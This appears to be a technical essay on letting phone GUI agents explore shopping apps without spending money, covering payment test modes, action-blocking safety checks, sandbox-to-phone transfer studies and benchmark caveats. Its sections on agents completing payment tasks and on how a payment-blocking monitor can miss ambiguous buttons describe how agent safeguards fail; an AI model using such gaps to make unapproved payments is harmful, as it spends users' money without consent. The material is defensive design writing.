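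Some payments have no separate hold. Stripe's examples are ACH, a US bank transfer system, and iDEAL, a Dutch payment method. With Afterpay, which splits a bill into instalments, the customer pays the first instalment at authorization and gets it back if the shop never captures the payment.

A shop may also take the money sooner than its staff expect. According to WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide*, a shop using its software can choose to capture payments later, but that choice doesn't apply to purchases through AI shopping services unless the shop also changes a setting in Stripe. A GUI agent using the ordinary checkout probably looks like any other customer, so the developer can't assume either immediate or delayed capture.

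### Ways to explore a checkout without paying

The available routes differ mainly in who can switch them on.

| Route | Who can switch it on | How far the agent can go | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-store test purchases | The app's developer | Through the purchase of digital items | A real charge, if the wrong account or payment method is active |
| A processor's test mode | The business that takes the payment | Through the whole checkout | A real delivery, if the test orders reach a shop |
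| A prepaid or virtual card with a limit | Anyone the card's issuer accepts | Through a real order | Real charges up to the limit, and real work for the shop |
| No payment method | Anyone, if the app allows it | Usually to the payment page | An order that needs no card |

Google lets Android developers name certain accounts as license testers for their own apps. A tester sees the normal purchase screens but can pay with test cards. One card always approves the payment, one always declines it, and others approve or decline it after a few minutes. Another approves the payment and then simulates a chargeback, in which the customer disputes the charge. An agent could use these cards to learn how the app handles different payment outcomes, including failed payments.

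A setup mistake can still cost real money. People who join an app's test programme without being license testers pay with their real cards. If a phone has several Google accounts, the purchase goes through the account that downloaded the app, which may not be the tester's. A license tester can also turn on real payment methods in Play Billing Lab, Google's app for testing purchases. Google displays a notice across the dialog for test purchases, so a script should check for the notice before letting the agent confirm.

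These methods can't be used to test an order for the carton of milk, because Google's *Payments* policy forbids developers from using Google Play's billing system for physical goods such as groceries, or for food delivery. The grocery company could use them to test the sale of an ad-free version of its app.

Apple's sandbox accounts can test in-app purchases and Apple Pay but can't buy anything in the real App Store. They work on devices running a development-signed version of the app, and creating them requires a suitable role on the developer's team. The grocery company could use them to test an Apple Pay order on an iPhone, but an outsider with the ordinary version of the app could not.

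To test card payments for groceries, the company would normally use its processor's test mode. Stripe's *Testing use cases* describes payment sandboxes that simulate charges, refunds and disputes without moving money through banks or card networks. The API keys, codes that the company's software sends with each request, determine whether a payment is real. Because the company controls the keys, an outsider can't switch them. Stripe's test card numbers work only in sandboxes, so typing one into a live shop doesn't help either. Paddle, another processor, keeps its test environment in a separate account and rejects requests that mix test and live credentials.

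A company can let an outsider into its test environment. Stripe, for example, lets administrators invite people to a sandbox without giving them access to live payments. Besides a login, the outsider would need a version of the app that connects to the company's test server.

Test mode prevents real charges, but a real shop may still prepare the groceries if the company's ordering system accepts the simulated payment and sends the order through. The company therefore has to disconnect the shop as well. Stripe also warns that one test can affect later tests with the same card, and advises using a different test card for each independent scenario. Otherwise, an agent's first checkout could change what it sees in the second.

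An outside developer who wants to go past the payment page can limit losses with a prepaid card, which holds only the money loaded onto it, or a virtual card, a card number that often comes with a spending limit the owner can set. But a $50 limit still permits a $40 food order, and a picker and a driver will work to fill it even if the developer doesn't want the food.

A card with no money on it isn't a reliable substitute for test mode. Repeated declines can look like someone checking stolen card numbers, so the operator may restrict the account. Some companies accept an order before they collect payment, and may expect the account holder to pay even if the card later fails. In someone else's app, it is safer to attach no payment method and stop before placing the order.

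### Charges and orders that need no card at checkout

An account with no saved card can still spend money. The developer should check for these cases before the first episode:

- **Free trials.** Starting one costs nothing, so the agent may record it as harmless, but it can become a paid subscription weeks later. Uninstalling the app or restoring the phone usually doesn't cancel it.
- **Saved wallets.** The app may be able to use a card stored in Google Pay, Apple Pay or the browser. Gift cards and store credit can also pay for an order.
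- **Carrier billing.** The phone company adds the purchase to the phone bill. This matters most on a dedicated phone with a SIM card, where the developer can remove the SIM and use Wi-Fi, or ask the phone company to block purchases and premium text messages.
- **Cash on delivery.** The shop sends the order and expects payment at the door.

Removing the saved card can backfire if the app accepts cash on delivery. The app may select cash as the next available method, and "Place order" then works without any payment details. No bank will decline the order, and the shop bears the cost if nobody is there to pay the driver. After removing the card, the developer should inspect the checkout by hand and keep the agent from making the final tap if the app offers cash or payment by invoice.

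Trials are much easier to study in test mode. In a Google Play test, a free trial lasts about three minutes and a monthly subscription renews about every five minutes, up to six times, so a developer can watch a trial become a paid subscription and renew in under ten minutes. Play Billing Lab also lets a tester use the same new-customer offer repeatedly without registering a new account each time.

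In somebody else's app, the agent should find out how to cancel a trial before starting one. If a trial starts anyway, the developer should cancel it immediately and record the end date outside the emulator. Closing the card is not enough, because the subscription may continue and leave an unpaid bill.

A refund is also a poor way to clean up after an order. The developer gets the money back, but the shop may already have packed the food, and some of it may not be fit to sell again. The payment also stays on record, marked as refunded.

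Disputing the charge with the bank is worse. Stripe takes the disputed amount and a fee from the shop's balance, and returns only the disputed amount if the shop wins. If an agent places an order by mistake, its developer should ask the shop to cancel it, and pay for the order if it is too late to cancel.

### Whether agents hold back from paying

A capable agent may not recognize a payment and stop by itself. Wu and colleagues tested agents on high-consequence tasks in MobileGym, where no real money could move. Seven tasks involved payments, such as transferring money, adding a bank card and renewing a subscription. Another seven covered account registration and closure, large transfers, and the deletion of messages or data.

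Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 64.3% of the payment tasks and 71.4% of the others. Qwen3.6-Plus completed 28.6% and 42.9%. The smaller models built for operating screens completed at most 10.7% of the payment tasks. Wu and colleagues found no explicit refusals in the records, so the smaller models failed despite trying, not because they were cautious.

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro completed none of the payment tasks but 71.4% of the other high-consequence tasks. With only seven tasks of each kind, one more success or failure in a single run changes a score by about 14 percentage points, so these percentages are too rough to rank models by how well they handle money.

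The agents had also been told to take these actions. Paying when a user asks for it may be what the user wants, and Wu and colleagues say that they measured whether agents could act, not whether they should have refused. The results don't show how often an agent would press "Pay" while exploring with no instruction to buy anything. The simulated apps also leave out the fraud checks that might stop some real payments. Still, a developer has no reason to treat an agent's reluctance as a safeguard, and a more capable agent may be more likely to complete a purchase.

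### Blocking the action or removing the means to pay

vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to add that safeguard on real phones. The phone maker's researchers trained an agent on hundreds of phones with signed-in accounts and live network connections. Every action first goes through a separate safety check, which blocks it if it involves money, private data or prohibited content. The company also uses this check in the released product, so the agent works under the same restrictions during training and afterwards.

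The agent can also stop itself with an action named "call_user", which pauses at a critical screen, such as a payment page, and returns control to the user with the information needed to decide. In the team's benchmark, an agent fails a task if it goes past a decision about money without using this action, even if it completes everything else. To select training data, three systems review each recorded run, and if any of them finds a safety violation, such as a direct payment, the run can't count as a success.

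Unlike an account with no payment method, a check like this lets the agent see the checkout as a customer with a saved card would. It can also stop the agent from sharing private data, and it catches cash orders if it treats every order as a use of money.

But the check has to recognize the payment before the tap, and a button labelled "Continue" may open another page in one shop and place the order in another. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* doesn't give a miss rate for its check. Even a small one could matter during a long exploration. If a check had a 99% chance of catching each payment attempt, independently of the others, an agent that made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of completing at least one.

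Removing the payment method from an account protects against accidental purchases even when nobody recognizes the purchase button. For exploration, this should be the first safeguard. A check on the agent's actions should be the second, to catch cash orders, payments from forgotten wallets and anything involving private data. The check matters more when an agent works for a real user, who will usually want to keep a card on the account.

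Either method leaves a gap in what the agent knows, because much of a shopping app appears only after someone has paid. In the grocery app, this includes tracking the driver, accepting a substitute for missing onions, changing the delivery time, reporting a broken egg and asking for a refund. BlueLM-GUI gives an example of the same gap, in which an agent compared the price of headphones in two shops but failed at the checkout because the account had no payment method. The developers kept the price comparison as a training example and cut the checkout from both the recording and the instruction.

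A developer who needs some of the missing screens can place one order by hand for groceries the team wants, and save screenshots as the shop packs and delivers the order. The agent can then study the screenshots without touching the live order. They will show ordinary tracking pages and perhaps a substitution, but not what happens after "Cancel order". To capture that, the team would have to let a shop start work on food that nobody intends to buy.

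## Which sandbox lessons hold on a real device and account

The screenshots from one grocery order show how the app behaved for one account, on one phone, on one day, and everything else an agent records in a sandbox has similar limits. When the agent later works for a real user, the app may be a newer version, the account will have a history, and tapping "Place order" will spend money. Transfer, the degree to which sandbox lessons still hold under these conditions, varies a lot with the kind of lesson.

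### Four kinds of knowledge

| Kind of knowledge | Example from the grocery app | How well it should transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic navigation and the meaning of common controls | A magnifying glass opens search | Well |
| Layouts that vary by version, region or device | The refund button is under "Help", below "Missing items" | Well until one of these changes |
| Screens that depend on the account's history | The home page shows a welcome discount | Poorly, if the agent used an empty account |
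| Events that a sandbox rarely produces | The bank asks for a code before it accepts a payment | Hardly at all, because the agent has no lesson to transfer |

This ranking is an inference, since the available experiments each cover only part of the table.

Wu and colleagues give an example of a control's meaning carrying over. They asked two versions of a model to publish a Reddit post on a real phone, in a community where every post needed a topic label. The untrained version kept pressing the grey "Post" button until it ran out of its 60 steps. The version trained in MobileGym pressed it twice, noticed an asterisk beside the missing label, chose one and published the post after 22 steps. It had not met this requirement in training, but it worked out that a grey button can mean an empty required field. Each version had only one try, so this is an illustration and doesn't give a rate. (The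 successful run also put a post on Reddit, so testing transfer can itself have side effects.)

Lessons about layout are less dependable. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* compared the routes for completing 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps. Only 44% of the tasks kept exactly the same route. In the others, the new version had added or removed a step, moved the starting point, renamed a control or put a distraction in the way. Three trained models also did noticeably worse on the newer versions, even when given routes that were correct for the older ones. Layouts can also change without an app update, because of advertisements, regional differences or A/B tests, in which a company shows different designs to different users.

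The account's history can change what the same button does. Suppose an agent explores the grocery app with an empty new account, then works for someone who has used the app for three years:

| What the agent opens or presses | Empty new account | Three-year-old account |
|---|---|---|
| Home page | Popular products and a welcome discount | "Buy again" and the user's regular items |
| "Checkout" | An empty address form | A summary with a saved address and card |
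| "Place order" | A request to add a payment method | The groceries are on their way |
| "Empty basket" | Removes the milk the agent added | Removes a week's shopping that the household chose together |
| "Sync contacts" | Uploads the second test account's number | Uploads several hundred people's numbers |

The precautions that protect people during exploration can make the riskiest controls appear to do very little, as the "Place order" row shows. The developer removed the payment method, so the agent may record that "Place order" opens a harmless form. Contact sync looks harmless for much the same reason. An agent should carry over a button's name and location to the real device, but not the belief that pressing it is safe.

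Adding a history to the test account narrows this gap. The agent might then find "Buy again", but a few invented orders won't reproduce three years of subscriptions, shared lists and delivery preferences.

### MobileGym's test on a real phone

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that sandbox training can transfer. Using three graphics processors, they trained a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, by trial and error on 160 simulated tasks. Its success rate on a separate set of 256 simulated tasks rose from 9.4% to 22.2%.

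The researchers then chose tasks to repeat on a phone. The untrained and trained versions of the model had each attempted every simulated task four times. On 26 tasks, the untrained version succeeded at most once and the trained version at least three times. Both usually succeeded on another 21, and 20 more had mixed results. Of these 67 tasks, the researchers dropped eight that involved irreversible actions or an account state they couldn't reproduce, leaving 59.

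| Where the model ran the 59 tasks | Before training | After training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 |

About 95.1% of the gain carried over to the phone (40.7 / 42.8). This is a strong result because the phone ran the real apps with different contacts, places and content, and a model that had only memorized the simulated screens would be unlikely to keep so much of the gain.

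The 95.1% figure is less precise than it looks because each version tried each task only once on the phone, while the simulated scores are averages over four runs. On the phone, the trained version completed 43 tasks and the untrained version 19. If the trained version had completed one more task, 99% of the gain would have carried over to the phone, and if it had completed one fewer, 91% would have.

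The choice of tasks also limits what the result means. Training raised the score by 42.8 points on these 59 tasks but by only 12.8 points on the full set. This doesn't necessarily exaggerate the retained share, because choosing tasks partly for good simulated results probably inflates those results, which would make the phone results look worse by comparison. But the test provides little evidence about the 189 tasks that both versions nearly always failed in simulation. The researchers tried 15 of those on the phone, and both versions failed them all.

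MobileGym also required the agent to enter its answers to questions in a form, whereas on the phone it could simply reply. On 12 question-answering tasks where training had clearly helped, the untrained version scored 2.1% in simulation and 25.0% on the phone. Some of the gain measured in simulation on these tasks may therefore have come from learning to fill in the form.

The most important limit for exploration is that the study dropped the eight tasks that depended most on irreversible actions and account history, where sandbox lessons are most likely to mislead. It also used a single phone, a Redmi Note 12 Turbo, so it can't show how well the training holds on other screen sizes or brands. Wu and colleagues call the experiment an "existence proof", which is fair because it shows that training in a simulated phone can produce skills that work on a real one.

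Those skills also differ from the notes an explorer writes. A model that has learned to look for missing fields can do so in any app, but a note that the refund button is under "Help" applies to one app and may be wrong after the next update. The 95.1% therefore can't be used to estimate how many notes will still be correct.

Even when the agent succeeded, it took slightly more steps in real apps. On tasks that asked it to change something, the trained version averaged 12.2 steps on the phone and 10.1 in simulation. A developer who sets a step limit from sandbox runs should allow some extra steps for real devices.

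### The case for real devices

Teams at Xiaomi, Alibaba and vivo argue that an agent has to learn on real phones. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes "a persistent gap between high benchmark scores and real-world usability". One reason the teams give is that some apps won't run on emulators. Another is that an agent that learns mainly from clean, successful recordings gets little practice at recovering from mistakes, although one wrong tap can change every screen that follows.

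Xiaomi's team uses failures to teach its agents. Annotators replay a failed run, find the step that went wrong and explain the correct action. If an agent keeps doing badly during a run, a stronger model takes over and shows how to recover. This seems a good way to teach recovery, but much of it would also work in a sandbox, where agents make plenty of mistakes too. Real phones are more useful for mistakes that only real services cause.

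In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's MAI-UI Team writes, "A model that performs well in simulation often fails on real devices." The team uses more than 100 phones and 150 apps. On these phones, interfaces change, permission requests and captchas interrupt tasks, and the network can fail at any step. The team considers the problem especially severe in China, where "super apps" combine many services and pop-ups are frequent.

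Alibaba's system also lets the agent handle some of these events by requesting missing information, asking for confirmation before a payment, or handing over the phone when a captcha needs a person. The task then continues from wherever the person left it. An agent can learn from this when to stop and ask, which it has little reason to learn in a sandbox without interruptions.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, from vivo, calls training on live apps "a source of robustness that no simulator can offer". It argues that most failures in real use come from a long list of individually uncommon conditions that a sandbox can't fully reproduce, including captchas, pop-up advertisements, unusual account states, unstable networks and old app versions.

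The most convincing argument for using real phones is that nobody can program an interruption they haven't thought of. But a sandbox can reproduce some known ones. Wu and colleagues designed MobileGym so that a developer could add pop-ups or change the network conditions, but they leave testing this for later. A developer could use real phones to discover interruptions, then have the agent practise the common ones many times in a simulated app.

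The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, since all three teams use sandboxes. Alibaba's team can run up to 10,000 at once, and the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* calls them essential for large-scale training.

A real phone doesn't provide a real user's history either. An agent on a team's training phone may meet a real captcha, but it won't see an account that somebody has relied on for three years.

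### What BlueLM-GUI's experiment compares

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes an experiment the vivo team ran on the value of its live training environment. The team took one model that had already learned from checked recordings and continued its training in two ways, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. In the offline version, the model learned from runs collected in advance, and nobody carried out the actions it chose. In the online version, a device carried out each action and returned the next screen.

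| Training | Success rate on MobileGUI-VBench-Basic |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.9% |
| Offline training on collected runs | 73.9% |
| Online training on live devices | 82.0% |

On MobileGUI-VBench-Basic, vivo's own set of everyday phone tasks covering 43 apps, online training raised the score by 7.1 points, while offline training lowered it by one. The team concludes that reinforcement learning needs a real-device environment.

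The experiment compares live interaction with old recordings, so it shows only that an agent benefits from seeing what its own actions do, which it can also see on an emulator. To isolate the value of real phones, the researchers would have needed a third version trained online in a sandbox, with the same tasks and number of attempts.

The report is also unclear about how much of the online training used real phones. It says all of it ran on real devices, but its description of the set-up mentions "hundreds of real devices and Android emulators". Some of the 7.1 points may therefore have come from training on emulators.

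The result gives developers a reason to let the agent press controls and watch what happens, rather than only study recordings. It doesn't show that the agent has to do this on a real phone.

### Why benchmark scores do not measure the gap

It is tempting to measure the gap between sandboxes and real phones by subtracting one benchmark score from another. All three teams publish a score from an emulated or simulated benchmark and one from their own real-phone benchmark:

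| Agent | Emulated or simulated phone | Team's own benchmark on real phones | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | 78.9% on AndroidWorld | 72.0% on RealMobile | −6.9 |
| BlueLM-GUI | 84.9% on AndroidWorld | 87.4% on MobileGUI-VBench | +2.5 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 82.1% on MobileWorld | 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real | +10.1 |

Each pair of benchmarks contains different tasks, which explains these differences more simply than the move to a real phone does. That move would have to make Xiaomi's agent worse and the other two better. AndroidWorld uses apps that need no login, whereas RealMobile draws on requests from real users and includes tasks that span several apps. A team may also have trained its agent on apps or tasks that resemble its own benchmark.

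Scores vary just as much between benchmarks that both use real phones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.9% on vivo's MobileGUI-VBench and 84.7% on Alibaba's MobileWorld-Real, based on the lead over it that the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives for its own agent. Moving between a sandbox and a phone can't explain this difference of almost 28 points.

Different definitions of success help explain the gap between scores on MobileGUI-VBench and AndroidWorld. In almost 40% of MobileGUI-VBench tasks, the agent should stop at some point and involve the user. AndroidWorld doesn't test this, so a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on the other even if its skills transfer fully.

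Teams also differ in which failures they count. If a login expires, the network fails or an app has a new design, vivo's researchers repeat the run and leave the failed one out of the score. This makes comparisons between models fairer. It also removes some of the events that are supposed to make real phones harder for agents, so an agent's score will be higher than its success rate for users.

Judging adds another source of error. AndroidWorld's code checks the state of the device, while many tests on real phones rely on an AI model to judge screenshots. Wu and colleagues checked 118 phone runs by hand and found that their AI judge got 12 wrong. A second judge model also made 12 mistakes, partly on different runs. Some of these errors cancel out in an average, but they are large enough to matter when scores differ by only a few points.

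A useful study would run the same agent on the same tasks in the sandbox and on a real device, judge both sets of runs the same way, and repeat each task several times. The MobileGym study comes closer to this than any pair of scores in the table, although it used only one phone and tried each task once.

### Making imitation apps more faithful

A closer copy of the real app should produce lessons that transfer better. To build MobileGym, people explored the real app and wrote down how it behaved. Coding agents then built the imitation, and people used both and reported back any differences. Wu and colleagues report that a typical everyday app took one person three to four days of work, so a developer could do this for a few important apps but not every app a user might install.

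Trace2World, the project that rebuilds apps from recordings, automates more of this work. Its checks on intermediate steps also help preserve details such as the confirmation before Meituan turns off quick pay.

Even an accurate copy reproduces the app only as it was when somebody recorded it, in that person's region and with that person's account. If everyone who made the recordings had a saved card, the copy may never show the page for adding one. A developer should therefore find out when and how the recordings were made, and attach that information to anything an agent learns from the copy.

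### Using notes that may be wrong

Some notes will be out of date however carefully the developer collects them, so the agent has to decide which ones to trust. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* describes a method for teaching this. A "prior" here is a route the agent found during exploration and now reads as advice, such as "open Help, choose an order, then tap Refund".

Before each action, the agent checks three things:

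- whether the route serves the same goal as the current task;
- whether the steps taken so far match the beginning of the route;
- whether the next suggested control is on the screen.

The agent decides whether to follow the route, use part of it or ignore it. If the app has renamed "Refund" to "Get money back", the agent should still follow the route. If the app has moved the button, the agent may be able to use the first two steps and find the rest itself. If the route explains how to cancel a subscription and the task is to get a refund, the agent should ignore the route.

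To train the agent, the researchers altered correct routes to imitate changes they had seen in real apps. They reworded some routes, and in others they removed steps, inserted irrelevant ones or replaced the ending. They also replaced some routes with complete routes to the wrong goal. The agent learned to choose the right response before choosing an action.

The training made bad notes less harmful. With ordinary training, a route with a wrong ending reduced how often an 8-billion-parameter model chose the right action by 3.7 percentage points, compared with having no route. With the new training, the same kind of route improved its accuracy by 8.2 points, presumably because the model could use the correct beginning.

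The results were more mixed when two smaller models had to complete whole tasks on emulators. With scores averaged over correct and altered routes, the specially trained models did 7.7 and 5.2 points better on MobileWorld than they did without routes. On AndroidWorld they did 2.6 and 1.7 points worse, although models with ordinary training lost 6.8 and 7.7 points. An agent that already knows its way around a simple app may therefore do better without notes of doubtful quality.

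The researchers also tested whether the models could recognize real changes between app versions. They used F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases or reports false ones. The average was 91 for routes the agent should follow, 64 for those it should ignore and 59 for those that were partly right. The 59 is the most worrying because an update will often leave a route partly right.

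All three checks can also miss the danger in "Place order". On the real account, the goal is the same, the earlier steps match and the button is on the screen, so the agent would follow the note even though the button now charges a card. The agent needs to know the conditions in which it learned the lesson as well as the route.

### From a sandbox note to a real account

The following procedure adds those conditions and gives the basis for each step. A step marked "inference" follows from the evidence above but has not been tested directly.

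1. Label every lesson with the app version, region, phone model, account condition and environment. Include the date, whether the account had contacts or a way to pay, and whether the agent made the final press. *Basis: inference. The Xiaomi team saves similar details with its runs, mainly for training and finding faults.*
2. Record the control's meaning, its position and its effect as separate lessons, because they go out of date for different reasons. *Basis: inference.*
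3. Compare the label with the user's phone and account. If the version, region or device differs, treat the position as a hint. If the account differs, treat the effect as unknown. *Basis: the comparison of app versions for position, and inference for effect.*
4. Recheck the lesson on the real account without changing anything. Go to the page through ordinary menus, read the control and go back. Don't flip a switch to see what it does, and don't open messages, which may mark them as read. *Basis: inference.*
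5. Follow the lesson, use part of it or ignore it. Ignore it if the agent can't tell which part is still right. *Basis: the tested method for imperfect priors, except for the rule about doubtful cases, which is an inference.*
6. Ask the user before the first irreversible use of a control. Show what will happen, who will receive it and what it will cost, and say if the agent has never seen the result. Ask again for every payment and every new recipient. *Basis: Alibaba's and vivo's agents both involve the user in consequential actions. The rules about first and repeated use are inferences.*
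7. Hand control to the user if a captcha, payment check or request for identification appears. Afterwards, add the event to that user's notes, without codes or other private details. *Basis: Alibaba's practice for the handover, and inference for the notes.*
8. Return to step 3 after an app update, a new phone or a major change to the account. *Basis: inference.*

Step 4 has to be brief and narrow. If the agent starts trying unfamiliar controls to check its notes, it is exploring again, this time on the user's account. The agent can't recheck some lessons just by looking, such as whether a second confirmation appears after "Place order". It should leave those marked as unknown until the user approves the action.

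For the grocery app, three lessons might turn out like this:

| Sandbox lesson | Where the agent learned it | What it finds on the real account | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mode is under "Display" | Emulator, older version, signed out | The page is now called "Appearance" | Use the switch and update the note |
| The plus sign adds milk to the basket | Test phone, same version, empty account | The plus sign is there, and the basket already holds 14 items | Add one carton and leave the other items alone |
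| "Place order" opens a form for adding a card | Test phone, same version, no way to pay | The checkout shows a saved card | Discard the lesson about the effect and ask the user |

In the last case, the agent should show the user the whole basket, the delivery address, the total and the card before pressing the button. The user may know that someone else in the household added the 14 items and hasn't finished shopping. If the user approves, the agent can record what the button did on this account, but it still has to ask before placing next week's order.
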